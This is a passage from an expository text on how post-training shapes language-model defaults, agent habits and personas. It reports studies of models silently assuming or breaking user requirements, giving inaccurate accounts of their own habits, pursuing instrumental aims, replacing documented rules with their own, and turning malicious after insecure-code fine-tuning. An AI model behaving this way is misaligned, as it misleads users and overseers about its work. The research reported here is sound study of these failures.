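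A change made in one training stage may not survive the next. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to pursue aims such as gaining resources because they serve almost any goal. The rate was 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 38% after DPO and 46% early in reinforcement learning, but below 25% in the final model. Other habits last longer. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute, had picked up from fine-tuning data. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but the habits generally persisted.

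### What raters and judge models reward

Lambert illustrates the typical result with the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" An early model might reply in one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The modern reply he shows requires no system prompt. It has a title, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a simple rule to remember and advice on when to see a clinician. It is more complete and easier to skim, and it offers several things the user did not ask for.

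People favour longer replies less than one might expect. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. The study concludes that no single feature, including length, can separate chosen responses from rejected ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from votes in which people chose the shorter response over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

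Reward models and judge models magnify these mild preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in preference data, and that judge models have their own bias towards wordy answers, which differs from that of human raters. It also cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies reward models' reliance on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and links it to differences between the chosen and rejected responses in their training data. In its review of earlier work, *BA-DPO* (2026) notes that lists, Markdown and emojis can also distort preference training, and that correcting for length alone leaves a preference for certain formats.

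This preference is partly justified, because longer answers often contain more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to remove the link between length and reward. Both made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

The Olmo 3 preference data shows a bias toward longer responses even though no human rated it. Some pairs were judged by GPT-4.1, and others matched a large model with a small one. Before filtering, the chosen response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs of each kind, in the second case because larger models write more. Ettinger and colleagues explain that judges and data-building methods have historically treated more information as more helpful, so a model trained on such pairs learns to write at length along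 with whatever else made the chosen responses better.

The reweighting formula shows how a small bias of this kind can become a model's default behavior. Suppose a judge compares two replies to the message about line 12. One only fixes the line, and the other also adds a test that the user didn't request. If the judge prefers the reply with the test in 55 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is only about 0.2. A model that originally added a test 20% of the time would then do so 41% of the time at β = 5 and 84% of the time at β = 15.

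This example goes beyond the evidence. The studies measure length, formatting and agreement, and none separates unrequested help from a fuller answer to the question. Judges who reward thoroughness probably also reward unrequested additions, since both add material that looks useful, but the size of that effect is unknown.

Developers can make answers shorter by filtering the preference data. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the Olmo team kept only pairs whose responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on benchmarks that favor long ones, especially in mathematics. In the team's informal "vibe tests", testers almost always preferred this model, and it later improved more from reinforcement learning.

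Benchmarks can reward a chatbot style that a model's developers dislike. In an appendix that parodies a chatbot's answer, with bold labels and pros and cons, Ettinger and colleagues admit that they have an incentive to maximise AlpacaEval "even if we don't like it", because high scores bring attention to a small laboratory. The version of AlpacaEval they report adjusts for length, but not for lists, bold text or offers of further help.

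## How agent training turns answering into acting

To repair line 12 instead of describing the repair, a model has to choose its tools well and stop at the right time. Developers train these skills on trajectories, which are complete records of runs, including the request, the model's messages and tool calls, and the results the harness returned. Qin, Xi and colleagues note in *APTBench* (2025) that the training methods are often instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers also use for chat. Agent training differs from chat training in its tasks and the source of the reward.

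Open-weight developers now compete on agent tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, ranks its 375-billion-parameter model first or second among open-weight models on most agent and coding benchmarks at its release. It also reports that this model scored higher than one of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 models on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use.

### Building tasks that a program can check

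Agent training needs environments, each with a place to work (often a code project), a set of tools and a program that checks the result. Writing environments by hand is slow, but other models can do much of the writing.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, document one such pipeline. They built it for a benchmark called TiGanEval and did not train a model on its output, but they intend it for training environments as well. It starts from a task with a complete specification and passes the task through four agents:

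1. A planner turns the specification into five requirements, each a yes-or-no check on the finished project. For each one, it names a file, record or experiment from which an agent could discover the requirement.
2. A builder writes the project, the records of past runs and a private checker, which tests the work on cases that don't appear in those records.
3. An auditor looks for contradictions and for files that give the requirements away.
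4. A calibrator replays the task and works out whether each failure comes from the agent or from a fault in the task.

People then run agents on every task, read the trajectories and fix any faults. This process produced 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. The agent has eight tools, including one for asking the user a question and one for submitting the work, and is limited to 120 turns and 360 tool calls. Liu and colleagues say that human review accounts for most of the cost, which limits how many tasks they can make.

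Once a developer has a set of tasks, they can have an existing model attempt them and keep only the successful runs, a method called rejection sampling. Qin and colleagues used it to prepare material for their benchmark, and had people check the agent runs they kept. When a task has no test, such as planning a holiday, a judge model can score the run against a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

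Fine-tuning on the surviving trajectories works as it does for chat. The mask m_t is normally 1 for the model's own messages and tool calls and 0 for tool results, because those come from the harness. The model learns to call a tool where a chat model would start explaining.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the checker scores the final state of the project. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, slightly simplified, x is that final state and r_i(x) is 1 if requirement i holds and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is

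U(x) = r_1(x) × r_2(x) × … × r_n(x)

The scores for each requirement are multiplied together, so failing one makes the total zero. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements succeeds in only 33% of runs. A developer could instead give partial credit by rewarding the share of requirements met, which TiGanEval also records.

In both cases the reward is a single number for the whole attempt. The group method from Olmo 3's training gives each attempt one weight, which applies to everything the model wrote in it. A lucky guess that passes the test therefore gets the same reinforcement as a careful inference, and so does any pointless search in the same attempt.

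### Why such rewards favour finishing over asking

Suppose the script crashes on line 12 because one row of a table has no date, and the user writes only "fix it". The agent could make the script skip the row or fill in a default date. Across many tasks of this kind, skipping is what the user wants 70% of the time, and a hidden test accepts only the repair the user wants. The average rewards then depend on whether anyone can answer a question:

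| Environment | Skip the row without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No user can reply | 0.70 | 0 |
| A simulated user replies, at a cost of 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In the first environment, asking the user a question ends the run, so the checker tests an unrepaired script. In the second, the user answers, the agent makes the repair the user wants, and the developer subtracts a little from the agent's score for taking the user's time.

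Through group-based training, these averages shape the model's habits. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one task, and seven skip the row while one asks the user. If no user can reply and skipping is right, the group's average reward is 0.875, so the attempt that asks gets a weight of −0.875 and training discourages asking. If skipping is wrong, all eight attempts score zero. A developer who discards groups with equal rewards, as the Olmo team did, would not train on this group, so the wrong guess would go unpenalised.

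With a simulated user, the same eight attempts instead make asking more common. The question gets an average weight of +0.175 and each guess gets −0.025, across the 70% of tasks where skipping the question is right and the 30% where it is wrong.

Rejection sampling has a similar effect before any reinforcement learning. If the agent asks a question in half the original runs and guesses in the other half, and no user can reply, only the guesses pass the test, so the fine-tuning data contains no examples of the agent asking. If a simulated user instead always answers and the agent then succeeds, about 59% of the runs that pass contain a question.

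Real training mixes many environments, and only some include a user who can reply. If the model can't tell which ones do, its average reward for asking is 0.90 times the share of environments with a user. This exceeds the 0.70 reward for guessing only when more than about 78% of environments have one. But if the prompt lists a tool for asking the user whenever one is available, the model can learn to ask in those cases and guess in the others. Developers can therefore encourage asking by choosing environments that reward it.

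An agent can also skip the row and add one sentence, "I assumed you want to drop rows without dates," so the user can correct the mistake. A test that only runs the script gives this agent 0.70, the same score as an agent that skips the row silently. Rewarding the added sentence would require a rubric or a judge that reads the final message.

An agent can also ask too often. If training deducts only 0.02 from the reward for each question the simulated user answers, the agent scores higher on average by asking whenever its best guess is less than 98% likely to be right, and real users would soon tire of such an agent.

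These calculations describe an invented task. To test the effect directly, researchers could train copies of one open-weight checkpoint in environments that differ only in whether a user replies, then count the questions each copy asks on new tasks. Comparing finished models gives weaker evidence because their training differs in many other ways.

### What finished agents do when information is missing

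Most agent benchmarks measure success, so they don't show whether the agent asked, assumed or guessed. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured those habits directly in *AGENTHABIT*. Three of the researchers and three language models first read 408 trajectories and looked for ways agents differed. They reduced 716 proposals to 23 behaviours, each with a fixed set of labels.

One of these is the handling of missing information. A judge model finds the first missing fact that could change the result and labels the agent's first response to the gap. The agent may:

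- ask and wait
- ask while going ahead
- go ahead and flag its assumption
- go ahead without flagging it
- leave out the part that depends on the fact

The AgentHabit benchmark has 86 everyday tasks, such as limiting a child's tablet use. Eighteen models attempted each task three times, which produced 4,644 trajectories. All the models had the same system prompt and the same four tools, which let them search the web, run Python, ask the user questions and deliver the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, and the team based its writing style and its tendency to accept or criticise answers on real chat data.

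The researchers hosted four of the 18 models themselves, all open-weight: GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemma 4 in three sizes (31B, 26B-A4B and 12B). The GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini models are closed. The researchers did not host the Qwen 3.7 models (Max, Plus and Flash) themselves, so it is safer not to count them as open-weight. The remaining models come from DeepSeek, Nvidia, Meta and Upstage.

Qwen and Google models often filled in missing information without asking the user or stating the assumption. GPT and Claude models, except for the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller who relies on public transport but receives a plan based on the unstated assumption that they have a car. The traveller may book a room before noticing. When a user's requirements contradicted one another, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict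 and offered an alternative, while Qwen and especially Google models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

Among open-weight models, this finding is firmest for Gemma 4. The Gemma models could have asked, because the tool was available and the user would have answered. Gemma and Claude had the same harness, so the harness can't explain the difference between them. The habits also held across tasks. When the team built one profile of each model from nine tasks and another from the other 77, the nearest match was the same model 80% of the time and the same family 99%.

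Training that rewarded guessing would likely produce this pattern, but other causes could too. Fine-tuning data in which every request gets a complete answer would also discourage the model from asking questions, as would judges who prefer complete answers.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. Three people labelled 17 trajectories, and any two of them agreed on 63% of labels on average. When at least two of the three agreed, the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, matched their label 84% of the time. The judge wasn't told which model had produced each trajectory, but it may still have favoured the style of Qwen models.

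The models did not describe their own habits accurately. Fourteen models each answered a questionnaire on the same behaviours ten times. In 91% of the answers, the model reported asking the user questions both before and after its first substantive answer, but in the actual tasks the models did this 16% of the time on average. The four open-weight models' reports about asking questions matched their behaviour least, with an overlap of 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical.

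Song and colleagues also tried to change the habits by imitation. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on trajectories from Claude Opus 5, the model whose habits were furthest from Gemma's, and separately used DPO to favour Opus's trajectories over Gemma's own. Similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO. Neither change was statistically significant.

By contrast, Dierking and colleagues shifted a model's default opinions within one pass through their training data, but their examples all pushed one opinion in the same direction. The AgentHabit trajectories covered only 86 tasks and differed from Gemma's behaviour in many ways at once. The result shows only that a modest set of another agent's runs did not change these habits, and large-scale agent training could still do so.

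Prompting changed some habits much more than others. The team told two Gemma models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least. When told to use decorative symbols extensively, the 31B model's rate of doing so rose from 16.5% to 98.4%. When information was missing, the rate of the requested behaviour rose only from 1.6% to 11.6% in the 31B model and stayed at 1.6% in the 12B model.

### When acting on an inference is good help

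Going ahead without asking can be what the user needs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally charges customers twice. A better agent reads the logs and makes sure that each order results in only one charge, a requirement the owner never mentioned.

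Instructions often leave out something important. The researchers sampled 100 sessions, averaging 17 user messages each, from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56% of the sampled sessions, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

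For the second figure, the annotators considered everything that had happened before the user's message, including errors from the agent's own earlier attempts, so it doesn't mean an agent could have worked out half the missing requirements at the start. The other 48% could not be inferred even with that evidence. Both figures also come only from coding, where files and logs hold a lot of information. Someone who asks for help with a holiday or a difficult letter usually supplies much less to infer from.

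TiGanEval tests whether agents can infer requirements that their instructions leave out. Each task has five requirements, and the partial instructions include none of them in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The simulated user doesn't know the rest, so the agent can't learn them by asking, but it can discover each one from the project. If a submission fails, the user reports a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent may try again, up to a total of four submissions.

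Each model worked under three conditions. In the literal condition, the system prompt told it to treat the instruction as complete. In the partial condition, the prompt told it to treat the same instruction as evidence and to investigate. In the full condition, it had the second prompt and the complete specification. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which five of the twelve models met every requirement:

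| Model | Weights | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, within four tries | Full, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Closed | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | Open | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | Open | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.6 |

The stronger open-weight models do most of these tasks well when the specification is complete, but their first-try success falls by more than 50 percentage points when the instruction is partial. They do better when the prompt tells them to investigate than when it tells them to follow the instruction literally, so they can make some of these inferences. Because neither prompt is neutral, the scores don't show what the models would do by default.

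User feedback mostly helps agents meet the requirements the user reports. The eight strongest models fixed between 37% and 59% of reported requirements by the next submission, but met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone reported them. A plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan and then carries it out, didn't help. Kimi-K3's first-try success fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 25.0% to 21.9%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

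Acting on an inference also has risks. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs in the partial condition. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own and kept defending it across submissions. In another 21, the agent ran a test that revealed the problem, but no edit fixed it. In 10, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. More initiative would not have helped in those first 25 runs, because the agent was already acting confidently on a bad inference.

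The benchmark's design suggests a sensible standard for good inferences. The planner may include a requirement only if any reasonable owner of the project would need it. Human reviewers then check that the available evidence points to one required behaviour. Charging each order once meets both conditions. A choice between skipping a row and filling in a date may meet neither, because reasonable owners could want different things and the files may not show which is required. A test for the repaired function on line 12 is useful but optional, because the repair works without it.

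The invented reward example can be extended to cover users who don't know the answer. Let p be the chance that the best guess is right, c the cost of a question, and k the chance that the user knows the answer. If the agent falls back on its guess when the user doesn't know, asking first earns

k + (1 − k)p − c

Asking is better than acting immediately when k(1 − p) > c, where k is the chance that the user knows the answer, p is the chance that the agent succeeds without asking, and c is the penalty for asking. With p = 0.70 and c = 0.10, the agent should ask if the user knows the answer more than a third of the time. For TiGanEval's hidden requirements, k is roughly zero, so a question only wastes time, and the agent has to raise p by reading the records. Asking is better when the files don't contain the answer and the user knows what they want.

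A checker that awards only 0 or 1 also doesn't account for the damage a wrong guess does. It gives the same zero whether the agent never touched a shop's payment code or made it charge customers twice. If a wrong guess scored −3 instead, an agent that guessed right 70% of the time would average 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. Stopping to ask a question, which still scores zero, would then be the better choice even with no user there to answer. A developer who wants an agent to be careful with payments or deletions has to make the reward penalize the harm.

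### How much of the ability comes before post-training

Agent training adds skill at using tools, and it also makes the model more likely to use them. A rough way to separate the two is

P(success) = P(the model acts) × P(its actions are right, given that it acts)

A model's success at agent tasks depends on its disposition to act and its ability to finish the job. As an invented example, suppose a base model treats a request as a job in 2% of runs and would complete 40% of the jobs it started, so it would succeed 0.8% of the time. If post-training raised the disposition to 95% and the ability only to 50%, success would rise to 47.5%, almost entirely because of the change in disposition. The real figures are hard to measure because base models struggle with the instructions and multiple turns of a real agent task.

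Qin and colleagues avoid that difficulty by turning successful trajectories into questions. A base model is given the task and the first few steps, then picks the best next plan from a list or writes the next command. In other questions, it has to locate a bug or choose a report that answers a query. APTBench has 5,982 such questions, 3,727 on software engineering and the rest on web research. Most prompts include three worked examples so the model answers in the right format.

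Some open base models did well on parts of this test. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the correct plan for setting up a code project 90% of the time and wrote the exact next setup command 42% of the time. Kimi K2's base model picked the correct bug fix in 66% of cases, compared with 44% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Qwen3-8B. Much smaller models did worse, averaging 24% (Qwen3-1.7B), 39% (Qwen3-4B) and 42% (Qwen3-8B) on the software questions.

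Across several models, the base version's APTBench score correlated strongly with the post-trained version's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues. Scores on general tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics correlated only weakly. Six models with nearly the same score on MMLU, a knowledge test, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The sample is small, but the result suggests that post-training builds on an ability that varies widely between base models.

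Some individual scores may be misleading. The largest GLM-4.5 base model scored zero at writing the next command in bug-fixing tasks, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The larger model did better on most other software questions, so a formatting problem or trouble with long prompts seems more likely than a complete lack of skill. Qin and colleagues also found that APTBench predicted agent performance better when they left out the longest prompts.

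APTBench measures only the second factor. In a typical planning or action question, the prompt already shows an agent at work, and the base model has to continue the run correctly. This doesn't test whether the model would treat "My script crashes on line 12" as a request for action. The worked examples also show what kind of output to produce, much as the fourteen sample conversations did for the 2021 assistant. A model could therefore score high on APTBench but, given only the user's message, write the rest of a forum post.

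A model can also be disposed to act but lack the ability to complete the task. In TiGanEval, the post-trained Gemma-4-31B-it completed only 1.6% of tasks even with the full specification. Liu and colleagues examined 18 failed runs by Qwen and Gemma models, and 14 ended in collapse, with the agent continuing to act without making progress, either repeating the same tool call or filling its context by rereading files. The harness may have contributed, since Qwen3.8-27B met under 1% of the requirements with a full specification while the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B met 42%.

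A model labeled "base" may still have been trained on agent data. Qin and colleagues say that developers increasingly add such data before post-training, and that some of the models they tested, including GLM-4.5, were trained this way. They attribute large gaps between models of similar size to this data. On the software questions, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 39% and SmolLM3-3B scored 24%. But these two models also differ in the rest of their training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent data.

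## What pre-training had already supplied

We can't tell from a base model's skill at agent tasks whether it is disposed to help. Its training text contains many examples of help, along with much else. Post-training might only bring out a helpful character that the model can already write, or it might create a new disposition.

### Two accounts of post-training

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects among characters, or personas, that the network learned to write during pre-training. They call this the persona selection model. To continue a story well, a network has to keep track of what the characters know and want. It has to do the same for the people writing in a forum thread or giving a speech. In one of their examples, a woman asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a plausible next sentence depends on his wanting the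 job and her not knowing that. Pre-training therefore produces a network that can write as many different characters. Post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the usual speaker in the assistant's turn and refines its traits.

This account predicts that training a network to give a certain reply will shift it towards the kind of character who would give that reply. This would explain why models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Models trained on the same code did not do this when the training prompts openly asked for it to be insecure, presumably because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice. Similarly, training on thousands of patient, helpful answers could shift a network towards a patient, helpful character, who would also help with requests that the training data never included.

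Post-training data consists almost entirely of conversations in which the assistant behaves as a knowledgeable, decent person might. A network that can already write in the voice of such a person can fit this data by adjusting that ability, and training probably adapts existing mechanisms more readily than it builds new ones. Marks and colleagues support this by noting that tools for extracting internal features from a base model usually also work on its post-trained version.

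On the rival account, post-training builds new dispositions, and builds more of them as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. A network that starts from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. It was not trained on text, so its goal-directed play cannot come from a character in a text. In agent training, the reward likewise depends on whether the tests pass, not on which character the transcript resembles. Enough of this training could produce a tendency to keep working until a checker accepts the result, even if no character in the corpus had that tendency.

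Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that post-training can add things pre-training did not supply. Small pre-trained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Some internal features also appear only after post-training. In one study they made up less than 1% of the features, but they often relate to typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing a request or responding to false information.

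An experiment on the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to interpret. The model had to complete a user's message that proposed flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, with heads for a probability problem about dice and tails for a script to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model, across 50 versions of the message, typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The model was writing the user's words, so a pure simulator had no reason to favour the task that the Assistant prefers. Post-training may have given the network its own preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other speakers' lines. The persona selection model can accommodate such leakage, which also makes it hard to refute.

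Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They describe a range of views, from a network that only simulates the Assistant to one that has aims of its own and plays the part. An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. If a developer rewarded engagement, for example, the network could learn to switch to whichever persona kept the user talking, even though no persona had that aim. They expect much larger post-training to make such mechanisms more likely. Their impression, which they have not tested by measurement, is that the account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the internal evidence towards the account.

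### How little training is enough

If helpful answers are already within a base model's reach, a small push should make them the default. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by removing what looks like the essential part of the training data. They took LIMA, a set of 1,030 selected instructions with responses, and deleted every instruction. The loss on each example was then

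−log p_θ(response | empty string)

The model could learn what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request. The researchers compared it with a copy of the same base model that they had trained on the complete pairs, and AlpacaEval's judge picked the better reply. They also trained models on single narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title. The table gives win rates against the model trained on complete pairs, so 50% would mean equal quality:

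| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B, February 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Python snippets | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on responses alone closed most of the gap. Some responses open by restating the request, which might have revealed the mapping from requests to responses, but OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after the researchers removed most of these openings. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the template with meaningless letters also did not change their conclusions.

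The likely reason is that base models already rank responses sensibly. Hewitt and colleagues gave models an instruction and compared the probability of the matching response with that of a response to a different instruction. The base version of Llama 2 gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the version trained on instruction-response pairs did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can rank replies this well and still never write one, because it gives other kinds of text a much higher probability than any reply.

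Suppose that after the message about line 12, a base model gives a proposed fix a probability of 0.002 and a tiramisu recipe 0.00001. Nearly all the rest goes to more of the forum post. Training on responses to unrelated questions might make every assistant-like text 10,000 times as likely relative to the forum text. The fix would then have a probability of about 0.95, the forum post about 0.05 and the recipe less than 0.01. The model would usually answer the question, even though the training contained nothing about crashing scripts.

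The results from narrow tasks are more surprising, since a poem is a bad reply to most requests. Models trained on poems still wrote ordinary biographies and recipes when asked, and wrote verse mainly when the instructions resembled the training data. The chess data hardly helped, possibly because a list of moves has little in common with a written reply. Hewitt and colleagues call the general effect implicit instruction tuning, meaning that models learn to follow instructions from training that nobody designed for that purpose.

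The researchers also got Llama 2's base model to respond more like an assistant without further training. They wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the resulting token probabilities by the model's own. The rules slowly raise the chance of ending the text, penalise repetition and change the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. This raised the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. It still lost about three in four comparisons, but the rules contain no subject knowledge and no examples of help.

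An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently found much the same in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained four base models on only the responses from three datasets of 1,000 to 52,000 examples, then had people judge the models' replies to 805 instructions. Raters accepted 84% of the replies from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 90% from the 9-billion-parameter version, averaged over the datasets. These two models won 37.6% and 40.0% of comparisons against versions trained on full instruction-response pairs.

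Including the instructions in training does help the model follow prompts somewhat more precisely. On a test that splits each prompt into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of the requirements after training on responses alone and 77% after training on instruction-response pairs. When one prompt asked for exam questions with the keywords in brackets after each question, the model trained on responses alone put the keywords before the question.

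An and colleagues then added refusals to the training responses, each explaining the safety rule behind it, and again left out the requests. The models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on complete request-response pairs. Nothing in the fine-tuning data linked refusals to dangerous requests, so the models must have learned that link in pre-training. Refusing is as much a part of the default as helping, and seems to need just as little training.

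These win rates make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the opponents were small models with far less fine-tuning than a release such as Olmo 3 Instruct. Both studies also cover only answering, not completing tasks or taking initiative.

### Measuring how superficial the change is

LIMA (2023) generalized from its results to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. Critics, including Lambert, objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving when models are fine-tuned on far more than a thousand examples. Because nobody had defined "superficial", the two sides could argue without addressing the same claim.

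Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min over programs P of { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program contains whatever somebody must add to the model to reach that score, such as a prompt, some training examples or a set of changed weights. Its length is measured in bits and doesn't include the pre-trained weights θ. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with a pre-trained model, but a very long one without it. No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers look for short ones, and the length of each is an upper limit on the shortest length. They use the model itself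 to compress prompts and examples, so text that the model already predicts well takes very few bits.

Without an added program, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Raising it further to 78.4% took a program about the size of a single photograph, and the researchers could not improve much on that. This partly reconciles the two sides, since a very small program is enough for a good score, though the best possible score may require a much larger one.

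Following instructions takes a longer program. On IFEval's checkable instructions, the base version of Olmo 3 7B reached its best score, 68.5%, with a program of 25 million bits, or about 3 megabytes. No program in the study got a network with random weights above 26.6%. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score.

In these terms, a default is a behaviour that needs almost no program. A pre-trained model can follow instructions well with a program of a few megabytes, and post-training cuts that to about a kilobyte or less. Part of the drop may come from training for the tests themselves, because the developers of both models in this comparison included training data for IFEval and the mathematics test in post-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. A change of disposition can also be important even when it takes few bits.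 For example, an order to refuse every request takes only a few bytes and makes an assistant useless.

Laubrock's tests with human and AI texts also show where in the network such changes occur. He scored the models' answers on a scale where zero is chance and negative scores mean the answers lean the wrong way. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. He then copied internal states halfway up the network from the base model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the states at the words of the summary left the score near chance, at −0.11, while copying those at the question that follows the summary restored it to 0.41. At that depth, the difference in scores came mainly from how the models processed the question, rather than how they represented the text.

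This broadly fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the change extended beyond the last layers. When Laubrock replaced the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with the fine-tuned model's, the base model's ability to tell the texts apart disappeared. Post-training can also improve how well a model uses the information it represents. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes picked out the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models did not use that information in their answers, but they did after post-training.

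He also added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary fine-tuning conversations for OLMo 2. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they now tended to be wrong. The base model already represented the relevant differences, and a small amount of training data determined how the fine-tuned model used them in its answers. If helpfulness works like these judgments, which nobody has shown, then pre-training supplies the representations it depends on, but post-training still determines how the model uses them.

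### Character traits in early checkpoints

The persona selection model requires that characters exist in the network before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of Olmo 3 7B. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. The researchers studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

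Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the team wrote short character descriptions instead. One introduced Alex, who intends to cause harm, and the model had to continue a passage about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Another version described a harmless Alex. A judge model kept only coherent passages that expressed the right character, and the persona vector was the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

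v = average activation (trait) − average activation (opposite)

The team tested this by steering the model with v while it wrote about a neutral topic and measuring how much more of the trait appeared.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, but the method could not find them until a checkpoint could write coherent passages. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The vectors kept changing direction, and the similarity between the earliest and final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

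Even so, vectors from early checkpoints worked on the finished Instruct model. Adding them made it more evil, sycophantic or impolite, so post-training had changed how strongly the directions acted without erasing them. Fine-tuning on examples weakened only the impolite vector, which makes sense because the example replies are polite. DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning weakened them only slightly further. Results on Apertus 8B were similar.

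None of these four traits is helpfulness, and developers try to remove three of them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues show that a model learns early how a malicious character writes, which supports the claim that pre-training teaches characters. The claim that the Assistant is one of those characters needs other evidence, such as the direction for assistant-like characters found in base models. Adding a vector also shows what the network can be pushed to do, but its default behavior may depend on something else.

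### Base models that have already read assistants

All these comparisons use base models to stand for pre-training, but recent base models have often been trained on assistant conversations. Some of this is deliberate. *OctoThinker* (2025), a study that prepared Llama base models for reinforcement learning, used a mid-training mixture of 89% web text, 10% question-and-answer data and 1% instruction data. For 20 billion tokens of training, that 1% is 200 million tokens, or 400 times as much as a thousand replies of 500 tokens each. Olmo 3's mid-training data also includes instructions.

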